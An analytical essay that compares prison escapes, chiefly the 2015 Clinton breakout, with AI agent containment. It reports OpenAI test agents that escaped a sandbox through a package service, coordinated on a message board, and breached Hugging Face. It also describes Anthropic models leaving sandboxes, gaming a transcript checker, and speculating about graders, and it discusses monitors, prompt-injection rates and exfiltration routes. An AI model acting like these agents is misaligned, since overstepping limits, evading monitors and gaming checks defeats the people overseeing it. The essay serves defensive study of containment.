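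Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, and that more than 90% of them soon joined in. One of the agents that declined wrote in its reasoning that what the rest were doing was "clearly unethical".

Much of this resembles the order created by the prisoners Skarbek describes. The agents divided up the work, recognised owners of shared equipment, and developed rules for vetoing or pausing an action. Prisoners turn to gangs partly because officials don't protect them or enforce their agreements, so better official governance might make gangs less useful. But the agents wanted help with cheating, which no official service should supply. OpenAI is instead training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

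### The same model with different instructions

The agents' behaviour depended partly on the software and instructions they ran with. Customers use OpenAI's models inside a harness, or runtime, with a system prompt. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, which include staying within bounds. The July test used a simpler set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily agents compromise computer systems outside their task, and found that the production harness and prompt can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

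Changing instructions takes far less work than retraining a model or rebuilding a sandbox, so this result is encouraging. But the experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI gives the ratio but not the two rates behind it. If 10% of agents would attack outside systems in the simple set-up and 0.1% in the production one, the number of attackers among 20,000 agents would fall from 2,000 to 20. That would be a great improvement, but if the agents can communicate, one of the twenty may find a way out and share it with the rest.

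The result also means that a developer can't call a model well behaved without saying in what set-up. The weights are the same in both cases, so a user who writes a careless prompt, or an attacker who gets hold of the weights, may see behaviour that the company's customers never see.

### A safe way to stop

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now wants them to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, instead of trying increasingly dubious alternatives. To teach this, it is making more use of graders that score how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for correctly recognising a broken task, asking about it or stopping.

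Suppose a task earns 1 point if the agent passes and 0 if it fails or gives up. If the task is impossible to pass honestly and cheating has a 2% chance of passing, cheating earns 0.02 points on average and giving up earns nothing, so training favours cheating. A grader that catches nine cheats out of ten reduces the average to 0.002 points, which is still more than zero. Removing the incentive requires either a penalty for getting caught or some reward for stopping.

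If success earns 1 point and a justified stop earns 0.3, cheating scores higher on average than stopping only when it works more than 30% of the time. But the same reward could teach an agent to give up too easily and declare every difficult task impossible, which users would soon complain about. An honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 points on average, so the agent would score higher by stopping.

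Developers can avoid this by rewarding stopping only when the task really is broken, but the grader then has to know which tasks are broken. Developers could break some tasks deliberately, for instance by removing a necessary file, and mix them with tasks they know an agent can solve, so that the grader would know when stopping is right. This wouldn't settle whether to reward stopping on ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks, since a stronger model may solve some of them next year.

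A complaints procedure can also reduce the reasons to break the rules in prison, because it gives prisoners with a problem an alternative to dealing with it themselves. The results from the US federal prisons suggest that the procedure has to work, though. An agent that asks a question during an overnight run may also get no answer until morning. The developer therefore has to train it to treat waiting as an acceptable outcome, and somebody has to read the question and fix the task. Otherwise the developer will keep giving new agents a task with the same problem.

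### Whether good behaviour can replace a wall

Anthropic's tests suggest that developers can greatly change a model's behaviour. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, so that there was something to find outside. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

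The newer model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 were really as inclined to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5, suspicion would have had to stop it in about 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have left. That seems a large effect for suspicion alone, but it isn't impossible, and a smaller effect could still make the true rate several times the measured one.

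A common objection to improving a model instead of confining it is that nobody can verify that its disposition is good, so a good disposition can't replace containment. Even if a model goes through 1,000 test scenarios without once leaving its sandbox, its true rate of leaving could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 3,000 violations, even if the model behaves the same way in real work as in tests.

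Nobody can fully verify containment either. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server. Still, a sandbox is easier to test than a model in one important respect, because it can't detect a test and change its behavior. Engineers can attack a proxy as often as they like, and it will apply the same rules to them as to a real agent.

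I think the reply is right that a good disposition shouldn't replace containment, but disposition still matters. A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs, so whether the agent misuses that access depends largely on its training. An agent that rarely looks for a way out also gives the sandbox fewer chances to fail.

Long Lartin relaxed its regime inside a maximum-security perimeter, and developers can do something similar. If a new model behaves much better in tests, they might let it work longer without interruption or write to more of a project's folders, where mistakes are easy to undo. The same test results would be a poor reason to put the cloud credentials back inside the sandbox.

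## How separate failures combine into an escape

Walls can be breached and AI models may misbehave, so prisons and AI developers use several layers of defence, hoping each will stop some of what the others miss. The extra layers help less if they tend to fail at the same time.

### Three checks and one shared cause

Suppose a prison has three checks, and each misses 10% of escape attempts. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

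**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.**

Now suppose that 5% of the time something disables all three at once, such as a power cut or a shift on which nobody does the rounds. Every attempt at those times succeeds, and the rest face the same odds as before:

**0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.**

The shared cause makes success about 51 times as likely. Adding a fourth check as good as the others would reduce the chance of success only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the time that all the checks are down would reduce it to 2.6%.

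An inspector who tests the checks one at a time could easily miss the shared cause. Over many days, the inspector would find that each check misses 14.5% of attempts (the 5% when everything is down, plus a tenth of the other 95%). Multiplying the three rates, the inspector would estimate that 0.3% of attempts get past all three, about a seventeenth of the true rate. To find the shared cause, the inspector would have to test all three checks on the same attempt.

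Repeated attempts also raise the chance of an escape. If the chance of getting through on any one night is 0.1%, someone who can try every night without penalty has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 nights. At 5.1% a night, that chance is more than 99%, provided the shared failure occurs at random from night to night. Someone who can see when the checks are down can wait for that night and needs only one attempt.

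### Four hundred checks at Clinton

On the night of 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They climbed through holes in the back walls of their cells and left through the tunnels under the prison. A federal agent shot and killed Matt three weeks later, and a state trooper caught Sweat two days after that. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses and published a 150-page report on the escape in June 2016.

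Nobody had escaped from Clinton before in its 150 years, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*. That record may have made the prison less safe. Nearly twenty years earlier, Czerniak and Upchurch (1996) had warned in *If It Ain't Broke, Break It* that prison administrators often assume their security works because nobody has escaped, and stop checking it.

Matt and Sweat had help from Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the tailor shop where they worked. She brought in hacksaw blades, and an officer who trusted the two men delivered a package from her to them. Sweat then spent 85 nights out of his cell, working on the route. Press accounts of the escape and of Leahy Scott's report, including Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* and Newser's *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape*, describe failures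 in at least six routines:

| Routine | What went wrong | What one proper check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Searching staff at the gate | Officers didn't search Mitchell's bag | Stopped that delivery |
| Controlling tools | Workmen left tools behind in the tunnels | Slowed the work |
| Searching cells | A recorded search of Matt's cell missed the hole in the wall | Exposed the plan 11 weeks before the escape |
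| Counting prisoners at night | Officers skipped counts or did them carelessly | Revealed Sweat's absence that night |
| Inspecting the tunnels | Regular inspections had lapsed | Found signs of the work |
| Investigating staff | Officials looked into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat from February but didn't interview relevant witnesses | Removed Mitchell from the shop |

The missed hole measured 18½ by 14½ inches, in a cell of about 48 square feet, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). A prisoner can hide a blade from an officer who searches honestly, but it is hard to see how anyone who looked at the back wall could have missed a hole that size.

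The written rule for night counts was sound. Business Insider's *The New York max security prison 2 murderers escaped from wasn't actually...* describes a requirement that officers see each prisoner's skin and detect breathing. But over the years, officers let prisoners cover themselves completely, and they stopped shining torches in prisoners' faces after complaints that the light woke people up. Both changes were considerate and would have done no harm on almost any night, but they left officers counting shapes under blankets.

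One officer who admitted falsifying records said that guards read books and did crosswords when they should have been on their rounds. A manager who relied on those records would have believed that officers were counting prisoners several times a night.

Staff should have made more than 400 checks during Sweat's 85 nights out, and any one of them, done properly, would have ended the plot, according to Leahy Scott's report, as quoted in a USA Today story carried by WTSP. If each check had independently had a 1% chance of being done properly, the chance that all 400 would fail would have been 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. With a 5% chance each, it would have been about one in 800 million. The checks were therefore closer to a single layer than to 400 separate ones, because they all depended on whether the officers on that block did real counts, and night after night they didn't.

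The prisoners also chose to leave on a night when an officer who didn't make late checks was on duty. An average miss rate is of little use to a manager facing an opponent who can watch the guards, because that opponent will wait for the worst shift. Staff discovered the escape at 5:30 a.m., five hours after a witness saw two men in his garden.

Some of the six checks would have been more useful than others if done properly. If an officer had found the blades in Mitchell's bag, the men might still have used the workmen's tools or asked somebody else for help. A proper count would have revealed Sweat's empty bed however he had got out of it. The count was the only check that didn't depend on guessing the method, and it also took the least effort.

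Leahy Scott blamed a "culture of complacency", which is fair but doesn't explain much about why the failures coincided. Trust may be a more specific explanation. Both men lived in an honour block, a unit for well-behaved prisoners, and one officer liked them enough to accept their paintings and arrange adjacent cells for them. An officer who trusts a prisoner has less reason to search his cell, look under his blanket or question what he is carrying, so a prisoner's good reputation weakens several layers of security at once. Staff shortages also contributed. Mitchell had long had a reputation for being too friendly with prisoners, but a supervisor testified that shortages and production pressures left no option but to put her in charge of the shop.

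### A package service with two other uses

OpenAI's sandboxes also had several layers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran in containers with no direct internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They did need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use a package service that it hosted itself and that could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI gives the following course of events in its technical report:

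| 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on the package service | |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | At around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Investigated an alert and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
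| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement and asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | Took over one of OpenAI's research clusters | Investigated a new alert, stopped the tests, recognised the agents' part in the breach and announced it |

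On 9 July an agent that had gained control of the machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, which the controls had to allow to reach the internet. The same service also connected agents that were supposed to be separate. The barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between one agent and another therefore both depended on this service doing nothing except supplying packages.

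The way OpenAI ran the test removed other layers. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters, standing instructions and second-model review that its customers' agents have. Its monitors for agents' written reasoning weren't running either. OpenAI had a sensible reason, since a test with the filters on would have measured the filters too, but its decision left the agents with the most freedom to attack under the least supervision. The review system flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. The decision is an example of the 5% case in the arithmetic above, in which one cause disables several defences.

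The message board then made one agent's success available to the rest. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of getting past every layer, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Once that agent had posted its method, any agent that read the post would have a far higher chance. Sharing a method helps prisoners less, because a prisoner can tell only a few friends and each of them still has to climb through the hole.

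The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the network monitoring tool. That tool raised the alarm on 19 July, but an agent with its credentials might have been able to interfere with it. The attack and the failure to notice it would then have had the same cause. Also on 19 July, agents running on another model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access, much as Sweat had found the workmen's tools.

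### Warnings that changed nothing

In both cases, people saw part of what was happening well in advance. Officials at Clinton were looking into Mitchell and Sweat four months before the escape. OpenAI's internal team saw the message board and the internet access more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Some of this was a failure to pass on information. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July takeover didn't know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Without that knowledge, the takeover would have looked to them like a fault in one piece of software, and they repaired it as one.

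But the responders on 27 June had traced the alert to the board and understood that agents were using it to move through the network, and they still advised that the test could go on. In a test of hacking ability, an alert about hacking can look like evidence that the test is working. Similarly, Mitchell's friendliness at Clinton was nothing new, and a supervisor who has seen something for years may stop seeing it as a warning. A better reporting line wouldn't have solved this part of the problem, because the report had arrived and seemed normal.

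### Repairs that left the opportunity

OpenAI's July repair dealt with everything the responders had found. They blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, revoked a credential that many agents shared, restricted the requests agents could make, and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But agents could still write to a place that other agents could read, and the service could still reach the internet. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but a later one succeeded less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

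In 2017, two years after the escape from New York's Clinton prison, another woman who worked in its tailor shop began a relationship with a prisoner and smuggled in sweets, beef jerky and cash. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that this time an officer noticed her behaving strangely, and the police arrested her. Mitchell was gone, but civilians and prisoners still worked side by side in the shop for months at a time. Inspector General Leahy Scott recommended making it easier to see into the tailor shops, and giving civilian staff more training in how prisoners manipulate people, only after this second case.

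The state had an earlier warning about escapes of this kind. In 2003, two murderers escaped from Elmira, another of its maximum-security prisons, in circumstances that Leahy Scott considered similar.

A prison system can't learn from an escape that nobody writes up. The California Office of the Inspector General's *Incarcerated Person Escapes* (2024) found that the state's corrections department had not produced an after-action report for every escape, although its own policy required one.

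### What New York and OpenAI changed

The two organisations made broadly similar repairs:

| Purpose | New York | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the barrier | More frequent and thorough cell inspections; searches of the tunnels | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two separate layers of network control |
| Tighten the trusted route | Metal detectors; stricter rules for officers | No access to the old package service from research sandboxes; fewer permitted destinations |
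| Notice trouble sooner | More cameras; thermal detection | Monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and tests |
| Make somebody act | Suspensions and new leadership at Clinton | A 30-minute rule for pausing work; clearer authority to stop a run |

New York's new equipment seems to have lasted better than its new habits. About two years after an escape from Clinton prison that cost the state $23 million in overtime, state officials made surprise visits to four prisons and found officers asleep on duty and basement doors unlocked. At Clinton and another prison, Upstate, they found mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock, which suggests that some officers had planned to sleep. Hospitals working to prevent suicides also found that changes to ward fittings outlasted training.

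The visits themselves worked, partly because the inspectors came from outside the department. They were fairly independent and had no reason to share the officers' view of what was normal. *O'Donnell Statement Regarding the Inspector General Report on Clinton Escape*, a state legislator's response to the 2016 report, blamed the oversight failures largely on biased internal investigations and called for a permanent outside ombudsman.

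Tighter security after an escape falls mostly on people who didn't escape. In this crackdown, many prisoners complained that staff had beaten or threatened them while searching for culprits, and a legal service filed a complaint on behalf of more than 60 of them.

OpenAI controls network access at two layers, the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure. Two layers should be much better than one, but they are independent only if they don't share an exemption. If both let the same service through because agents can't work without it, a flaw in that service defeats both. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services for this reason. It is also developing automated attacks, run by its own models, to test whether the barriers still hold, since a series of small, unrelated changes can open an unintended gap.

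OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is not a fully independent test of them. People also had more notice than that at the time. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, and the tests continued.

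The 30-minute rule is therefore probably the more important change. The most severe monitor alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone now has to justify continuing the work instead of justifying a pause. This is the better default because a needless pause wastes some computing time, while a needless delay may expose another company's passwords.

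The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The alert was genuine, so the responders should have paused the test if the rule applied. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI is still working out which behaviour belongs in that category. Responders who saw network scanning as a normal part of a hacking test might have given the alert a lower rating, and then the half-hour would not have started.

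An agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server and posted them on the message board 26 minutes later. Under the new rule, the responders could still have been discussing whether the alert was real. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. Automatic shutdown would be quicker, but every false alarm would stop real work, and staff who lose enough work may start asking for exceptions.

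Outsiders know least about the part of the incident where people had the best chance to intervene. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review leaves out the sightings in May and the decision in June. The public relies on OpenAI's own account of those earlier events, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. New York's Inspector General, by contrast, could question the officers who had skipped the counts, though some refused to cooperate even with immunity from prosecution.

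### Keeping the supervisor out of reach

An agent's supervisor is the program that checks its requests, attaches credentials and keeps the log. If the agent takes over the supervisor, all three defences fail together. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock, which uses two virtual machines, to remove this shared cause of failure.

The Airlock paper compares three places to put the supervisor. In most current systems, it runs on the same host computer as the agent's sandbox, so an agent that breaks out of the sandbox into the host can reach it. A developer can instead put the agent and the supervisor together in one protected virtual machine. This keeps the host out, but leaves the supervisor exposed if the agent takes over the machine. Airlock gives each its own protected machine. The agent's machine has no network or storage device that works independently, so whatever it sends or saves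 has to pass through the supervisor's machine, even if the agent has complete control of its own.

Airlock can also record log entries in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. If an agent later took over the supervisor, investigators could detect any tampering with earlier entries. The ledger can't ensure that an entry was true when it was written. Officers at Clinton logged rounds they had never made, and such a ledger would have preserved those false entries. Airlock's log is more trustworthy mainly because the supervisor writes it, not the agent. It covers what crosses the boundary but isn't a complete record of what the agent computed inside.

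Tamper-proof logs would probably have made little difference at OpenAI. The agents tried to alter their records to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Those logs contained the evidence, and people had looked at some of it.

Airlock slows some work down. In the tests, one kind of connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than an ordinary connection within a single machine. At that rate, a ten-second transfer that depends entirely on the connection would take between 20 and 33 seconds. Small file writes were also slower. These figures come from a development board that approximates the intended hardware, so they may change on real chips.

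The design also requires trust in the processor, its lowest-level software and everything in the supervisor's machine. Its main attraction is that these are smaller and better defined than a whole operating system. But if a company ran thousands of agents this way, they would all depend on the same software, and one flaw in it could open every sandbox on the same day. The design doesn't eliminate the kind of covert channels Lampson described, either.

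More fundamentally, Airlock doesn't prevent misuse of approved services, and OpenAI's package service was one. Agents behind Airlock could still have left messages there and exploited the service's flaws to reach the internet, because they would have been contacting an address the supervisor permitted.

Closing that route would mean changing the service. If agents could only read from a fixed collection of packages, on a machine with no internet connection, they could not leave notes there or get out through it. The drawback is that a package missing from the collection would stay missing until a person added it, and a missing file led an agent to leave the first message in May.

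## Where the comparison breaks

New York's investigators had to reconstruct the Clinton escape from witnesses and falsified records, while OpenAI could look up what its agents had typed. A developer has several advantages like this over a warden, and also several disadvantages. These differences change how much weight each prison lesson deserves.

### Records and reruns

Anthropic monitors the contents of most internal traffic with Claude, from ordinary work as well as tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document published with the model, it reports that the model tried to get around a network proxy in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it monitored. An officer watching a wing would probably never notice something that rare. In the formula for cell searches, *s* is the chance that staff search a cell on a given day, and complete logs let a developer keep *s* at one.

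Logs don't raise *d*, the chance that a search finds what is there. In one session, a second model checked the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and told Opus 4.8 to keep working as long as failing tests appeared there. Opus 4.8 opened the checker's script and concluded that the checker was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and set out to print enough clean output to push the old failures out of the part the checker read. The full log still recorded all of this, and Anthropic's separate monitoring found it. So the prison advice to search in more than one way applies to logs too.

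Developers can also create the comparison groups that prison researchers rarely get. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.8, it had other models probe the model in about 2,600 simulated investigations, and the investigating model could rewind a conversation and try something different. Some investigations continued real sessions in which a model had done something reckless. New York can't rerun David Sweat's first night in the tunnels with one extra guard on duty to see whether he would still have escaped.

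Reruns strengthen the case for attacking a barrier before relying on it, as Biermann's group discussed doing with its toothbrushes. But a rerun is informative only if the model treats it like the original. As cheema notes, Anthropic's constitution says Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that it doesn't always do so. Opus 4.8 consistently rated transcripts of real internal work as more realistic than nearly all the test transcripts, so reruns that start from real work are probably better evidence than invented scenarios.

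Developers can also wipe a container at the end of a session, so prison rules against hoarding matter less for agents. Anthropic reports that the share of an agent's context that survives between sessions keeps growing, and if that continues, these rules will matter more.

### Exact rules and trained characters

A proxy has no incentive to bargain for a quiet shift, as Sykes's guards did, so for AI the lesson about bargaining applies to the people who write the proxy's rules. They hear from every user whose work the proxy blocked, and they can always stop the complaints by adding another entry to the allowlist.

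Exact enforcement also depends on the software that does the enforcing. Across Anthropic's products, the standard components (virtual machines, containers and filters on what a program may ask of the operating system) held, and the custom allowlist proxy failed. Anthropic attributes this to the many years that well-resourced attackers have spent testing the standard components. A developer should therefore trust a long record more than a warden should, provided that the record belongs to the component and not just to the company. Clinton's 150 years without an escape were poor evidence because they covered only what the people held there had tried. A container system that thousands of companies use has faced far more attempts, and when someone finds a flaw, everyone can install the fix.

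A developer's largest advantage over a warden is probably training, because it helps form the model's character, whereas a warden receives adults whose characters other people formed. This strengthens the case for the social approach at Long Lartin, which tried to influence behaviour instead of only blocking it.

Training can teach the wrong thing, though. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic calls the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders the most concerning trend in its training, although it found no matching increase in bad behaviour. Similarly, a parole board can't easily tell whether a prisoner who has learned what it likes to hear has also reformed.

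### Copies, speed and new generations

As Said pointed out, people can copy a model but not El Chapo. Copies cause problems even when they stay where they are and never pool their discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends one email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it.

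Suppose an email of this kind has a 1% chance of fooling a reader. If a thousand people judge it independently, each email fools about ten of them. If a thousand copies of a model all react alike, 99 emails in 100 fool none of them and the other one fools them all. The average is ten in both cases, but an attacker who can rent the same model can try out emails in private and send only the one that works. (Real copies don't react exactly alike, but Anthropic's February exercise suggests that they can come close.)

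The lesson that a second reviewer helps is weaker when the reviewer is another copy of the same model, and the lesson about shared causes of failure is stronger. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all the exercises in which Claude broke into real organisations. Copies do have one advantage for the developer, because a correction reaches every copy it runs, while a prison has to teach its thinking-skills course to one group after another.

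Agents also work quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly as usual. At that speed, an agent could do 75 minutes of its usual work in the half-hour that OpenAI allows for checking a severe alert, unless it had to wait for other computers. Night counts and monthly cell searches depend on an escape taking longer than the gap between checks, as it did at Clinton. Speed weakens any measure that relies on a later check and makes barriers that are already in place more valuable.

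Prisoners as a group are about as clever as they were fifty years ago, but the AI model Fable 5.2 came out only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI now makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

Newer models aren't reliably safer, either. On a test of prompt injection that allowed 100 tries, attackers succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against the older Opus 4.7. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the UK's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A sandbox's good record with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will contain the next, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

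### A hundred tries at 0.1%

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.**

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Opus 4.7 are about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100, so attackers succeeded somewhat less often than this formula would give.

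That gap by itself may mean nothing. A true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and it would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts. Rounding can't explain the gaps in some other tests, including one of an older model that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes:

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
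| Opus 4.7, selected known attacks | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, trained attacker, coding | 2.3% | 60% after 200 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, trained attacker, controlling a computer | 0.46% | 7% after 200 | 60% |

(The last two rows are for Opus 4.7 with its written reasoning switched on and Anthropic's extra safeguards switched off.)

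In the last row, which is the clearest case, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks, or 2,800 in all. If the one-attempt rate of 0.46% is an average over all of these attempts, as it appears to be, the attacker succeeded 13 times. The 7% figure means that the attacker ever succeeded on only one of the 14 tasks, so all 13 successes must have come from that task, at a rate of about one in 15 attempts.

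Attempts at the same task share whatever makes that task weak or strong, so repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal where there is a weakness and hardly at all elsewhere. The same explanation would fit the 5–6% for Opus 4.7, because Gray Swan, the security firm that ran that test, used 19 scenarios, and one in 19 is 5.3%. This would be better for a developer than a small risk spread evenly over everything, because fixing one weakness could remove most of the danger, but a developer who sees only the average won't know where that weakness is.

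A figure such as 0.1% also depends on which attacker the model faced. Anthropic has called the 100 attempts against Opus 4.7 adaptive, but Gray Swan selected them from a pool of attacks that had already worked on several models. The attacker in the coding test is a program trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Gray Swan has since trained a version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, Claude Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts and the newer one in 91%.

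Anthropic considers this a very permissive test, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up and each failure may give them away. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would succeed only about 2% of the time, however many times they were willing to try. Without detection, they would be certain to succeed eventually. This strengthens the argument for a point of no return like the one at some state prisons, though such a point helps less if the attacker can open a new account every day.

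Customers can make these calculations only if developers publish the numbers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by spring 2026. Only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grows with repeated attempts.

### Escapes that leave no empty bed

The night count would have been the best check at Clinton, but it is probably the prison routine that transfers worst to sandboxes. It reveals an escape because the prisoner is missing from his cell. Data can leave a sandbox as a copy while the original stays in place, so a developer has to measure what crosses the boundary instead.

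*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a survey of ideas for confining AI, notes that a system of several petabytes couldn't easily leak out over current connections, but one of a few gigabytes could. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the sandbox can send at most 10 megabits a second. Copying the weights would take a little over nine days, which gives somebody a fair chance to notice. Sending a 100-character password would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A speed limit can therefore protect weights quite well, but it can't protect passwords, so they have to stay out of the sandbox altogether.

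### Tools that the job requires

A prison can take away El Chapo's tools, his phone and most of his company because it doesn't need him to do any work. A developer has no reason to run an AI agent that can't do its job, and Turchin thinks a very well isolated AI would be good for little except abstract mathematics. The lesson about removing dangerous objects is therefore weaker for AI, because a developer can remove few such objects without making the agent useless.

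Even targeted restrictions can make an agent worse at unrelated tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, these safeguards lowered Fable's score by about five points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

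When the safeguards flag a request, they pass it to an older model, and this created another weakness. In the coding test with the better-trained attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, usually after the hacking safeguard had handed over the request, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. This pattern holds only for the coding tests, although paddo writes as if it held for all of Anthropic's attack tests. In a browser test, 8 of the 29 successful attacks involved no older model. A second kind of safeguard, which inspects tool results for hidden instructions, cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%.

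So a measure against misuse by users made the product easier for outsiders to attack. Prison managers who banned visits had a similar problem when drugs arrived by other routes. The lesson about displacement is therefore more important for developers. They need to test their safeguards together, because this problem arose even though each safeguard did what it was meant to do.

### Threats and punishments

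A prisoner who fears losing visits or a release date may choose not to use a gap in the fence, though the supermax studies showed that the evidence for deterrence is mixed even for people. It isn't clear what the punishment would be for an agent. The copy that broke the rule ends with its session whether or not anyone finds out. Retraining changes how later copies behave, but it does so by changing their dispositions, whether or not any copy fears it.

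Turchin considers whether the threat of shutdown might still work on an AI that can't rule out being in a simulation. It might behave well in case its supervisors are watching and would switch the simulation off if it misbehaved. Turchin doubts this would restrain every AI, because one that cares only about making paperclips may see nothing wrong with what it is doing and would do it in a simulation too.

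In Anthropic's simulated copy of the malicious-package incident, two newer Claude models did severe harm only after recognising that they were in a simulation. Encouraging agents to think they may be in a simulation could therefore also increase the behaviour a developer wants to prevent. This makes the prison system of charges, hearings and lost privileges of little use here, unlike measures that remove the opportunity for harm, which don't depend on what the agent fears.

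### How much to expect of containment

Turchin largely shares Yampolskiy's view that containment can delay a superintelligent machine's escape but can't prevent it, and proposes a plan, modeled on a nuclear power station, to make the most of the delay. The AI's design should be as safe as possible, monitors should shut it down at the first sign that it is turning against its owners, and isolation and last-resort measures should back up both. Turchin counts about 30 measures and supposes that each fails 90% of the time. If they fail independently, they all fail together 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰). A shared cause that disabled everything 5% of the time would raise that to 9%.

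Turchin also wants to ration use. If people ask a powerful AI only 1,000 questions, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a tragic error, there is a 90% chance of getting through them all without one. At 10,000 questions the chance falls to 37%, and at 100,000 it is about one in 22,000. Nobody is rationing today's agents. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it had 481 million transcripts to go through. (These came from much weaker systems than the ones Turchin fears, so the one-in-10,000 figure doesn't apply to them.)

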